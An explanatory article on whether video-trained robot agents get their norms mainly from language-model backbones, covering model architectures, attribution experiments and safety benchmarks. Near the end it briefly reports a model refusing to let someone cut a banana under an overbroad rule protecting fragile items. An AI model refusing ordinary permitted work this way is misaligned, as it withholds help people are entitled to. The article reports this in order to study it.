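# Whether video-trained agents' norms come mainly from their language-model backbones

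## How robot agents are built from text-trained and video-trained parts

A robot agent is a machine controlled by a neural network, which chooses its movements from camera images and, in nearly every current system, an instruction in words. Developers describe many of the newest agents as learning from video, since recordings of people at work supply much of their training data. Most of these agents also contain a language model (a network trained to predict text) or a part derived from one. Text and video both record a great deal of human conduct, so a robot's considerate behaviour could come from either. There is little direct evidence on which matters more.

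Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a mug, and the only mug in view is on someone else's desk. The robot could just take it, but many people would ask first. If the robot asks too, an observer couldn't tell from the question alone where that tendency came from. It may come from web text about borrowing things, video of people asking, a late round of training in which the developer rewarded caution, or a separate program that plans the robot's steps.

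### Norms, and three stages at which they can fail

A norm is a shared expectation about how one should act in a situation, beyond what the task itself requires. When a robot fetches a mug from someone's desk, gripping it firmly enough is part of the task, while asking the owner first is a matter of norms. A descriptive norm is what people commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what people approve of or consider required. The two can conflict. In a house where everyone borrows everyone's mugs, the descriptive norm is to take the mug, but the owner may still think that one ought to ask. A camera mostly records descriptive norms, because it captures disapproval only if somebody frowns or says something.

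For a norm in the training data to make a robot polite, the robot must know the norm, notice that it applies, and act on it. Knowing means being able to state the norm, as when a model is asked in writing whether one may take a colleague's mug and answers that one should ask first. Noticing means recognising from the scene that the norm applies, for instance because a jacket hangs over the chair and the coffee in the mug is still warm. Acting means letting the norm change what the robot does, so that it asks instead of taking the mug. These terms describe what a system can do under test and imply nothing about inner understanding. A robot that takes the mug may have failed at any of the three stages, and leaving the mug alone doesn't show that a robot followed the norm, since it may only have failed to see the mug.

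### Vision-language-action models

Developers most often build a robot agent from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model extended to take images or video as input and answer in text. The VLM serves as the backbone, the large pretrained network whose weights the agent starts from. Developers then train it further to output movements, which turns it into a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a kind of robot policy, a network that maps what the robot perceives to what it does next. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, call the VLM-based design the standard architecture for this class of policy.

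Inside a VLA, a vision encoder cuts each camera image into small patches and converts them into tokens, vectors in the same format as those that represent words. In *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), the chip developer Huixi Technology reports that an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 64 tokens in its chosen backbone, Qwen3-VL, and 256 in the backbone of an older robot model. The language model processes the image tokens together with the tokens of the instruction. An action head then turns the resulting internal representations into motor commands for a short series of movements. The robot carries these out, and the cycle repeats with new camera images.

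The recipe goes back to RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that wrote movements as text instead of using a separate action head. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) divided each continuous component of a movement (the shift and rotation of the hand, the opening of the gripper) into 256 steps and gave each step a token from the VLM's existing vocabulary. They phrased each job as a question about what action the robot should take, and the model answered with a string of numbers. They trained it on the VLM's original web data mixed with demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen.

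RT-2's performance depended heavily on its backbone. On objects, backgrounds and rooms that were missing from the robot data, it succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems. It could also carry out requests it had seen no demonstration of, such as moving a can to the person with glasses. When Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch, without the VLM's weights, it did very poorly. A version that kept the pretrained weights but then saw only robot data generalised less well than one that also continued to see web data, which they attributed to forgetting. They found that the web data helped the robot use its existing motions in new situations but did not teach it new ones.

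Knowledge from web pretraining can therefore influence a robot's physical actions. That norms also transfer is an inference, because RT-2's test instructions stated the desired result (the can, the person) and the robot succeeded by delivering it. None of the reported tests required the robot to meet an expectation that the instruction left out.

RT-2 could not have asked about the mug, whatever its backbone had learned, because it could output only movement tokens during robot tasks. Brohan and colleagues imposed this restriction so that the robot always received a valid command. The closest RT-2 could come to restraint was holding still or ending the episode. A policy of this kind could in principle still follow a norm that requires only movement, such as keeping a full glass away from a laptop.

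Newer VLAs mostly separate the action head from the backbone. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that the model of that name, made by the company Physical Intelligence, has about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion belong to a backbone that starts from Google's Gemma3, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that outputs 50 movement steps at a time. During training, the action expert uses everything the backbone computes, but its errors are not used to adjust the backbone. The backbone still goes through a good deal of robot training, which changes the original language model somewhat, because it learns to predict movements in a coded form alongside web questions and plain text.

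Many robots also have a planner, usually a VLM, that picks the steps for a lower-level policy to carry out. Kawaharazuka and colleagues don't count a system as a VLA if its planner only selects from a set of ready-made skills. This distinction also helps in tracing norms, because a planner can withhold a command to move without influencing how the arm moves after a command is sent.

### World-action models

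A world-action model (WAM) is built on a video-prediction model. It takes in the latest camera frames, the instruction and the current state of the robot's joints, then forecasts together how the scene will look over the next moments and which movements will bring that about. The robot executes those movements. According to NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?*, the forecast stays in a compressed form at runtime, so the system never has to draw full pictures. At the desk, the model might forecast the gripper closing on the mug. How likely that forecast is depends heavily on what followed in similar scenes in the training footage, and on the instruction.

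NVIDIA switched from a VLA to a WAM within its GR00T product line. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a VLA, in which a VLM's output feeds the module that generates movements. GR00T 2, which the company presented in November 2026, is a WAM. NVIDIA built it on Cosmos, its family of world models, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). The conduct of two robots called GR00T may therefore come from quite different pretraining.

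A WAM also relies on language. The instruction normally passes through a text encoder, a text-trained network that turns an instruction or caption into the vectors that steer a video model. The video model may also have been trained on a lot of text. Cosmos 3, the June 2026 version, was trained on text, images, video, audio and action data, as The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* reports, and can also serve as a VLM. NVIDIA's announcement of GR00T 2, as relayed by the press, names Cosmos but not the version. GR00T 2 would even count as a VLA under Kawaharazuka and colleagues' definition, which requires only images and words as input and control commands as output. The glossary in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* distinguishes VLAs from WAMs by the pretrained model from which the policy starts, which is more useful for tracing the origin of norms.

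### Five routes by which a norm can enter

The parts described so far give the robot five possible ways to acquire a tendency to ask about the mug. The examples below show only what the designs allow, and experiments would be needed to determine how much each way contributes in practice.

- It can come with the backbone's weights. A language model has read countless exchanges about borrowing, trespassing and other people's things, and a VLA starts from whatever the weights retain of them.
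- A planner above the policy can supply it, from its own pretraining. In Google DeepMind's current system the planner is also the part that talks to people, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, mentions a test of whether it requests human help when uncertain. Planners can be slow, however. GR00T 2 works with a separate language program on long jobs, and when sorting rubbish the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, Infobae reports. A norm that calls for a quick reaction, such as pulling back when a hand reaches for the same mug, could hardly arrive by this route.
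- Text encoders and captions can bring it into a video model. If the caption of a training clip says that a woman asks before she borrows a mug, the words single out the asking as the thing to notice.
- Human video and robot demonstrations can show it directly. They can also teach the reverse. Somebody who steers a robot arm to collect demonstrations picks up whatever the instruction names, and a thousand such recordings contain a thousand mugs taken without a question.
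- Post-training can add it. This is training after pretraining that shapes behaviour, for instance on safety questions or refusals. It may happen before the robot developer receives the backbone or after the robot policy exists.

The routes overlap, since a planner has its own backbone and post-training. Some training signals also don't fit neatly into any of the routes. In the data for π0.7, people scored episodes of robot behaviour from 1 to 5 for quality and marked mistakes, and at runtime Ai and colleagues always request quality 5 and no mistakes. These labels give annotators a way to express approval, which raw video lacks. The paper's examples of mistakes are failed grasps and wrong subtasks. If the annotators had also marked it as a mistake whenever a robot took a mug from an occupied desk, the model could have learned an injunctive norm from the same labels.

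### What current systems learned from

Four recent systems combine these parts in very different ways. Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 does not state what the model learned from. Parada named Gemini 2.0 as the basis for the first Gemini Robotics in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*. NVIDIA's own page classes GR00T 2 as a WAM, while the hours of training data in the table come from press coverage of its launch. The last entry, FDM-1, controls a computer rather than a robot, using keystrokes and mouse movements. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes it as trained without transfer from a language model.

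| System | Design | Starting point | What it was trained on | Where words enter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 (July 2026) | VLA with a VLM as planner | Not stated; Gemini 2.0 for the first version | Not stated | Instructions; the planner | Parada |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | VLA | Gemma3, a VLM | Robot demonstrations, robots' own attempts including failures, human video, web questions and text | Backbone; instructions; a policy that names the next subtask | Ai and colleagues |
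| GR00T 2 (November 2026) | WAM | Cosmos, a world model | 402,730 hours of human head-camera video, 10,184 hours with hand-held grippers, 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots | Instructions; a separate language program for long jobs | NVIDIA for the design, Infobae for the rest |
| FDM-1 | Computer-use model trained on video | No language model | Part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings | About 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts | Standard Intelligence |

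None of the four is a pure-video agent, meaning one with no component pretrained on text and no captions or written instructions in its training. FDM-1 comes closest, but its training included transcripts.

### Two positions on the origin of conduct

On one view, a robot's norms come from its language model. Text states norms outright, gives reasons for them and covers situations that people rarely film, so a robot built on a language model needs further data only to connect what the model has learned to the robot's cameras and motors. RT-2 lends this view some support, since its backbone supplied concepts that no demonstration contained. The difficulty is in making that connection. The glossary in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* calls this the grounding gap, the persistent shortfall between what a model has learned about language and what it can reliably bring about in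 the physical world. Because of this gap, a robot can take a borrowed mug even if its backbone has learned the right norm about borrowed mugs.

The rival view is that robots learn norms from watching people. Many norms are never written down, such as how close to stand to someone at a desk or how to slow a hand near someone else's belongings. Video records these as motion, which is the form a robot needs. Human video is also far more plentiful than robot data. GR00T 2 had about 17 hours of human head-camera video for every hour of remotely operated robot data. But restraint is hard to see in video. A person who walks past a colleague's mug out of respect looks just like one who isn't thirsty, and people who wear a camera to record a work task may seldom have to decide whether to use someone else's things.

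Hardly any developer defends either view in these terms. Those who favour video mostly cite physical skill. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, the NVIDIA research model behind GR00T 2, and argues that VLAs struggle with unfamiliar physical motions in new environments. The robot maker 1X makes a similar case in *From Video to Action*, which says that internet video supplies "world dynamics" that carry over to new objects and tasks. VLA developers advertise skill too. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) highlights tasks involving new kitchen appliances and laundry.

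NVIDIA varied the share of human video in GR00T 2's training from none to all of it, and the success rate of a real two-handed robot rose from 50% to 70%, according to the Russian press report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). This is good evidence that watching people helps a robot finish tasks, but the success rate doesn't measure how considerately the robot acts. A robot that snatched a mug off a desk would have counted as successful too.

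*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, which argues for video training, acknowledges that VLAs excel at "semantic generalization", roughly handling new objects and instructions by their meaning. Recognizing that a mug belongs to someone is arguably such a task, in which case the concession favours the language backbone as a source of norms. Reaching past a person without crowding them seems more like a motion task, so the argument for video training might apply there. Norms may well divide along this line, but the experiments above were not designed to test this.

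The NVIDIA post with the glossary predicts that the winning design will be a hybrid of VLA and WAM, and π0.7 is already partly such a hybrid. Besides its language backbone, it uses a second model, which starts from a 14-billion-parameter image generator and produces pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds ahead. Ai and colleagues train that model partly on human video and say they want it to pass what it learns to the robot through the pictures. A π0.7 robot at the desk would thus receive a subtask in words and a picture of the near future, and either one could indicate that the robot should be holding the mug.

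## How to tell which part of an agent a norm came from

The most direct way to test whether a robot's norms come mainly from its language backbone would be to train four agents with the same body, the same robot demonstrations and the same test scenes. One agent would get both text pretraining and video training, another only text, another only video, and the last neither.

C(T,V) is an agent's compliance rate, the share of test scenes in which it acts as the norm requires. T is 1 if the agent had text pretraining and 0 if it didn't, and V is defined the same way for video training. C(0,0), the rate for an agent with neither, will usually be above zero, because robot demonstrations teach some conduct and because an agent can comply through lack of skill, as when a robot arm leaves a mug in place only because it can't reach the desk.

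### A worked example

Suppose the four agents face many scenes like the one with the mug on a colleague's desk and comply at the rates below. All the numbers are invented.

| | No video training | Video training |
|---|---|---|
| No text pretraining | C(0,0) = 0.20 | C(0,1) = 0.35 |
| Text pretraining | C(1,0) = 0.30 | C(1,1) = 0.65 |

Text and video together raise compliance from 0.20 to 0.65, a gain of 0.45. Removing text from the full agent lowers compliance by C(1,1) − C(0,1) = 0.30, or 67% of the gain. Removing video instead lowers it by C(1,1) − C(1,0) = 0.35, or 78% of the gain. A team that ran only the first test would conclude that the norm comes mainly from text, while a team that ran only the second would conclude that it comes mainly from video. Both calculations are correct, but the percentages add up to 145%.

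The excess comes from the interaction between the two sources:

C(1,1) − C(1,0) − C(0,1) + C(0,0) = 0.65 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.20

Text alone adds 0.10 to the baseline and video alone adds 0.15. The other 0.20 appears only when the agent has both. Perhaps text supplies the rule about other people's mugs, and video supplies what a desk looks like when its owner has just stepped away. Removing either source also removes the whole 0.20, so each removal test includes all of it in the measured effect of the source removed.

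An interaction can also be negative. If either source alone were enough to bring compliance to 0.65, removing one would not lower compliance, and a team that relied on removal tests would wrongly conclude that neither source mattered.

Interactions of both kinds are plausible in real systems. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that text and visual data can help or hinder each other in joint training, depending largely on how complex the data are. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM extra training before turning it into a policy for a simulated humanoid. Training on locating named objects raised task success by 0.9 percentage points, training on first-person views by 0.4, and training on predicting movements by 0.5. With all three combined, success was 49.5%, the same as with none. This may be partly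 because every mixture had 800,000 examples in total, so combining the three left fewer examples of each.

### What "mainly" should mean

One way to avoid double counting is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among contributors. It averages what each source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. Text adds 0.10 if it arrives before video and 0.30 if it arrives after, so its averaged share is 0.20, or 44% of the gain. Video adds 0.15 or 0.35, which gives it 0.25, or 56%. In symbols, text's share is

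½ [C(1,0) − C(0,0)] + ½ [C(1,1) − C(0,1)]

and video's share follows by exchanging the two roles. The shares now add up to the whole gain, because the method splits the interaction evenly.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) defends using the Shapley value for training data because no other rule satisfies the same set of fairness properties, including that a source that never changes the result gets no credit. Splitting joint effects evenly between sources is still a convention, and it doesn't show how text and video combine inside the network. The paper also offers a way to estimate each source's share during a single training run, at the scale of foundation-model pretraining. That would save a team much retraining, but a robot agent usually goes through several separate runs, often at different companies.

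We can say that a norm comes mainly from text if text's averaged share is more than half of the gain. With only two sources, text's share minus video's share equals C(1,0) − C(0,1), so text has the larger share exactly when the text-only agent complies more often than the video-only agent. Unfortunately, developers hardly ever build the video-only agent.

Any conclusion about which source a norm mainly came from should include the size of the interaction. In the invented example, the video-only agent does slightly better, but 44% of the gain appears only when the two sources are combined, so "it takes both" is a better description than "mainly video". The conclusion also applies only to the norms tested and the amounts of training data used. An agent might learn queueing mainly from text and keeping a polite distance mainly from video, and averaging the two results would hide this difference.

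The four-agent design also holds planners, robot demonstrations and post-training constant, so it does not test their effects. Testing every combination of the five routes from the previous section would take 32 agents.

Leaving text out completely is hard. T isn't 0 if captions stay in the image or video data, or if the agent's vision encoder learned by matching pictures to words.

Researchers also need to control the amount of training data, because removing a source means less training overall unless other data replaces it. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) handles a similar problem by fixing text at 250 billion tokens and adding between zero and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Every model therefore sees the same amount of text, though some get more training in total. The added data barely changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks but improved answers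 to written spatial questions. So a text test can't by itself show that an ability came from text, since visual data may have contributed.

### The closest existing experiments

No published study appears to have trained all four agents and scored them on norms, although one could exist in a neighbouring field using different terminology. Each of the closest experiments lacks something essential.

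Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the right kind of training in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They start their models from random weights because, they argue, a pretrained language model's existing knowledge makes it hard to tell what later multimodal training added. They compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same text plus an equal amount of multimodal data. The model given raw, uncaptioned video predicted held-out web text slightly better than the text-only model. This corresponds to comparing C(1,0) with C(1,1), except that the score is text prediction. Their other tests cover image generation, image question answering, and navigation, and none concerns norms. Their default image encoder was also trained with language, so even a video-only model built on it would be indirectly exposed to text. They also tried raw pixels and encoders trained without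 language, so the components for a cleaner video-only model exist.

Among robot studies, *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a cross. It trained a VLA and a WAM on between 1% and 100% of the same collection of first-person human video, with the amount of robot training fixed. Going from 1% to 100% raised the VLA's success on simulated kitchen tasks from 38.3% to 43.8% and the WAM's from 39.6% to 45.4%. That is 13 more successes in 240 trials for the VLA and 14 more for the WAM, so on this measure there is no sign that human video helps one design more than the other, though the VLA improved somewhat more at predicting wrist movements. But neither model was trained without text, since both learn from detailed captions that a VLM wrote. The backbones also differ in size, with about 4 billion parameters in the VLA's and 14 billion in the WAM's. And the success rates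 count every finished task, regardless of how considerately the robot acted.

*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) compares how closely video models and language models that read captions match people's judgements of which social scenes are alike, but no agent acts in the study.

### Tests that change one part of an agent

Building four matched agents would be expensive, so researchers mostly change one thing in an existing design. Six such tests could help trace a norm to its source. Most published examples measure only task success, but a team could measure norms the same way.

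The most common method is to swap the backbone, keeping the action head and the robot data but replacing the pretrained network underneath. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with nine VLMs. *mimic-video* (2025) pairs the same action decoder with a video model and with a VLM, and *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) adds image generators to the comparison. If compliance changed after a swap, the backbone would clearly matter, but its training text might not be the cause, because backbones usually also differ in size, visual training and post-training.

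A second option is to start from random weights, which removes everything the backbone contributed but also much of the robot's competence. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, success on a set of tabletop tasks fell from 92.4% to 66.6%. Competence depends on video backbones too, and a policy in *TAPESTRY* (2026) reached only 13% when trained from scratch. A robot that fails this often will spill things it was trying to keep upright and leave behind things it was trying to take. It will therefore break and follow norms by accident, which makes a change in its compliance rate hard to interpret.

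Removal tests can also remove more than the intended component. *LeanWAM* (2026) reports that removing the video model lowered success by 3.6 points, but notes that this variant also lost the tokens that carry predictions about the world. The drop therefore measures the effect of removing a whole training pathway. The same caution would apply if a team removed a language backbone that was also the robot's only means of reading the instruction.

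Freezing the backbone keeps its weights fixed while the action head learns from robot data. If the robot still keeps a full glass away from a laptop, robot training can't have put that norm in the backbone, though it may have put it in the action head. Training a second copy with an unfrozen backbone would show whether robot training strengthens or weakens the norm. Freezing can also change the robot's skill. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing only the vision encoder hurt the performance of every VLM they tried it on, whereas in *LeanWAM* the policy did better with a frozen video model (84.6%) than with a fine-tuned one (79.6%).

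The cleanest way to test whether an agent can get a norm from its backbone's training text is to change only that text. A team could train two copies of a backbone on the same data, except that one copy's data also includes documents about an invented rule, such as that nobody moves a blue mug before noon. Both copies would then get identical robot training that includes no blue mugs. If only the robot whose backbone was trained on the rule left blue mugs alone in the morning, this would prove that a robot can get a norm from text, but not that its ordinary norms came from text.

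Yuan and colleagues ran a version of this test for skill. They kept the human movements but cut each caption to two words, a verb and an object, and the robots' predicted wrist movements became less accurate. But they also shortened the captions at test time, so the drop in accuracy may have come from learning from less text, from receiving vaguer instructions, or from both.

Researchers can also present the same situation as text and as an image. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) did this with written stories and comic strips, and the models it tested reasoned better about norms in the stories. Such a gap suggests that noticing is the weak stage, since the model evidently has the norm. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to planning. It gave Gemini 3 Pro a simulated first-person view and an everyday goal,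 and the model followed the relevant unstated norm in 21.6% of scenes. Adding a written description of the relevant objects and people, without mentioning any rule, raised the figure to 67.1%, while providing five general norms retrieved from a database raised it only to 24.5%. This is good evidence that the planner already had the norms and was failing to pick out what made them apply, but it doesn't show where the planner learned them.

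The last test examines the network's internal activity through probing and steering. Probing means training a simple classifier on that activity to predict some fact, for instance that the mug belongs to someone. Steering means altering the activity and watching whether behaviour changes. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, while steering can show that the robot uses it. For evidence about a norm's origin, a team would have to find the same internal feature in the VLM before any robot training and show that altering it in the finished robot changes whether the arm reaches for the mug.

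### What can mislead these tests

The effects of post-training are easy to mistake for those of pretraining when the backbone was post-trained before the robot developer received it. The VLA in *EgoStudy*, for instance, starts from the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL. If such a robot asks before taking the mug, it may have learned this mainly from a few thousand post-training examples of cautious answers, and little from the many web stories about borrowing in its pretraining data. Comparing the backbone with its version from before post-training would separate the two effects. Tong and colleagues avoid most of the problem by testing their models at the end of pretraining.

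An agent's instruction can hint at a norm or state it outright. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by varying the hint while keeping the scene and goal fixed. Across three planners, compliance was 24.7% with no hint, 43.9% when the prompt named a broad category such as traffic rules, and 63.8% when it stated the rule. In scenes about staying out of private rooms, compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. Even a request like "fetch the mug politely" could therefore account for much of a robot's good behaviour. Hints also bias the comparison between sources, because an agent without language can't use them. They would raise C(1,0) and C(1,1) but not C(0,1), making text look more important than it is.

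A robot's lack of skill can look like bad norms or good ones. A robot that knocks coffee over a laptop may just have a weak grip. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) partly controls for this by counting unsafe conduct among successful runs, which excludes robots that can't do the task. In its kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs violated at least one safety condition. But the violations include excessive contact and disturbing nearby objects, which could result from either clumsiness or disregard for safety.

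Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a better remedy in *HazardArena*. They build pairs of scenes that require the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They also record whether the robot's hand comes within 10 centimetres of the target, whether the robot reaches a nearly irreversible point, and whether it finishes. A robot that completes the slot task but stops short of the socket is showing restraint. Failing at both tasks is not evidence of restraint. When they trained four VLAs only on the safe scenes, the robots got better at the safe tasks but also carried out more of the dangerous ones. Avoiding a power socket tests safety more than manners, but the design would work equally well for norms. For example, one mug could sit on an occupied desk and an identical one on a shelf of shared cups, at the same distance from the arm.

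A robot may do the right thing for an irrelevant reason, such as waiting behind someone because its planner is slow. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores models on the visible facts and reasons they give to support an action, as well as on the action itself. Separating right actions from right reasons is still difficult. In a test of the scoring, answers with correct actions and facts but the wrong reasons scored 0.83 out of 1 overall. People also differ about the right action. Two annotators working independently on the same clips had an agreement score of 0.81 on which actions were reasonable, but only 0.61 on which one to choose. A compliance rate that accepts only one correct action would therefore count some reasonable conduct as a violation.

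Nobody can tell the video-only agent in words what to do. Researchers could instead give it a goal image, such as a picture of the mug on the user's table, or a demonstration, as in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026), where a human video serves as the robot's reference for the task. In that work the robot's hand follows the demonstrated path closely, so a demonstration can convey a manner of acting along with the goal. Whether the person in the video asks before taking the mug would then hint at whether the agent should ask. A demonstration with a mug that belongs to nobody would be more neutral. For a fair comparison, all four agents should get the same picture or demonstration, including those that can read instructions. They also need a way of asking that doesn't require speech, such as pausing with an open hand, or the test would score the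 video-only agent as rude merely because it can't talk.

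## What the language backbone knows about norms and when it applies them

Until someone trains the four matched agents, the case for the language backbone rests on less complete evidence. The strongest version of that case combines several claims. A VLM's training text describes norms in more detail than a camera could record, including the exceptions and the reasons. The model processes pictures and text in the same network, so a picture of a situation can call up what it learned from text about that situation. Training it on text alone changes how it responds to pictures. Planners that break a norm often follow it once someone describes the scene in words, without stating any rule. If all of this holds, a robot that takes a colleague's mug already has the right norm somewhere in its weights, and its developers should work on getting it to recognize that the mug has an owner.

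Experiments support each step to some degree. The last step is the shakiest, because the same results fit other explanations.

### How a picture can call up a norm learned from text

The language model inside a VLM receives a picture only as image tokens, which a small connecting network has put into the same format as words. Developers train the system to predict text paired with pictures, such as captions. To predict a caption about people waiting at a counter, the system needs the image tokens to affect the language model much as words about a queue would. The language model already associates queues with joining at the back, because the two often occur together in text. Once a picture produces similar activity in the language model, the model can use that association for pictures too, even if no caption mentioned queue-jumping.

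However, the language model can fail to apply a norm it knows if the vectors leave out relevant details of the scene. If captions mostly name the main objects, the vectors may encode "mug on a desk" and little about the jacket on the chair or the steam from the coffee. The language model would then have no cue to apply norms about borrowing.

If this account is right, changing what a VLM does with text should also change what it does with pictures. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) using unlearning, which is further training that makes a model stop producing certain outputs, in this case harmful answers. They trained the models on text only, then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer. Across six datasets, the rate fell below 8%, in some cases to nearly 2%, both for written requests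 and for requests that combined text with a picture. Adding pictures to the unlearning data brought no further benefit and took up to six times as much computation.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) compares unlearning on text with unlearning on pictures. Attacks using pictures with equivalent harmful content succeeded 0.4% of the time after unlearning on text, while written attacks still succeeded 13.9% of the time after unlearning on pictures. This is roughly what one would expect if the model translates pictures into terms it learned from text. A change in how it handles those terms would affect both kinds of input, whereas a change learned from pictures may depend partly on visual details that written requests don't contain. That explanation is an inference, though, and the paper also warns that safety gained through unlearning is often shallow.

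These experiments show that text-only training can control how a VLM responds to pictures. They are less informative about manners, because a model needs to detect few details to recognize a plainly harmful request, while the mug on the desk looks harmless unless the model takes the jacket and the warm coffee into account. Unlearning is also a form of post-training. It seems likely that stories about borrowing in the pretraining data affect responses to pictures in the same way, but neither experiment tested this.

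While working on planners, Zhao and colleagues also produced evidence that concerns norms directly. They trained NormPredictor, a small VLM built from a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, to look at a first-person picture and name the norm that applies. The training set had 1,100 generated pictures, each with a two-sentence description that GPT-5.4 wrote after being given the norm. They trained only the language model and left the vision encoder and the connecting network frozen. On 550 new scenes from a simulator, NormPredictor named the right norm 67.3% of the time. The frozen visual features must therefore have contained enough information to identify the norm in many scenes, and training only had to change how the language model used it.

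NormPredictor may simply have learned to recognise each situation and output the matching rule, because its training pictures covered the same eleven kinds of situation as the test scenes. Its accuracy also ranged from 34% for waiting in a queue to 100% for offering an older person a seat. Without a score from before this training, it's hard to tell how much of the knowledge was already in the model.

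### Written rules for a model that already knows them

A larger body of evidence about what backbones know comes from ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's benchmark for what it calls semantic safety. The term covers common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues generated most of the scenarios automatically because staging dangerous scenes with real robots would be too risky (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025).

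The researchers based the scenarios with pictures on frames from videos of ordinary tasks in homes and offices, filmed by mobile robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a VLM, suggested a change that would make each scene more precarious, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Context matters because picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table's leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. A separate, text-only set of scenarios draws on 338,265 injury cases from 2023 in US emergency-department records. People then voted on which instructions were undesirable, and a model's alignment rate is the share of its judgements that match theirs.

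Without any rules to follow, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's answers 83.6% of the time across the benchmark. On the injury questions, it scored 89.7% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.6%. Newer models may well do better, but these results suggest that backbones of that period had already learned a good deal about what a robot shouldn't do.

Sermanet and colleagues then gave the model a constitution, a list of written rules placed at the start of its prompt. Gemini had generated the rules along with the scenarios, including one against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. An automatic process merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists, leaving out duplicates and rules that clashed. Although the procedure was aimed largely at danger, one resulting list of 64 rules also covers respect for other people's privacy and property and the need for consent before acting, which would apply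 to the mug.

They also had a language model amend the rules by repeatedly inventing a case in which following a rule would be wrong and rewriting the rule to handle it. Amending one 32-rule constitution this way five times raised its alignment rate from 68.7% to 80.6%. The alignment rate averages two very different tests. In normal mode, the model judged whether the instruction violated the constitution. In adversary mode, the prompt stated that the model's sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey the constitution.

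| Rules in the prompt | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, the 32 rules at first made the model agree with people less often than it had with no rules. After the rules were amended, it agreed with people 3.1 percentage points more often than it had with no rules. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Most of the improvement from amendment came in adversary mode, where the model could no longer rely on its own judgement and had to take its values from the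 written rules.

The normal-mode figures are better evidence of where the norms come from. The highest reported, 88.8%, came from a constitution of only two rules built around the idea of a good person. Two rules can't contain much information about chainsaws or peanuts, so the model must have supplied nearly all of it. Gemini wrote the generated constitutions it then judged by, so they mostly repeated what it could already state. Rules can also cause mistakes. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

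This evidence all concerns judging instructions in words. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that in the automatically generated picture questions, one can often tell whether an instruction is bad without looking at the picture. To correct this, they made a small set by hand, with instructions such as placing a finger under "this", which can't be judged without the picture. ASIMOV therefore mainly tests knowledge of norms and is a weaker test of noticing when they apply.

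*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's follow-up, which puts more weight on whether models notice danger. The researchers turned injury reports and operating limits into realistic generated pictures and videos, including videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, and tested whether models see the danger and trigger an intervention. They also used post-training to teach models to reason about the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much it can lift. The improvement from that training can't be attributed to what the backbone learned from web text.

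Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics 1.5 also states directly that the robot models inherit Gemini's safety policies for dialogue because they are built on Gemini checkpoints, which are saved sets of the model's weights. These policies cover how the robot talks to people, so a robot could follow all of them and still pick up the colleague's mug. Developers also instil such policies largely through post-training, so the claim is consistent with the view that a robot's norms come from its backbone, but it doesn't show that they come from the text used in pretraining.

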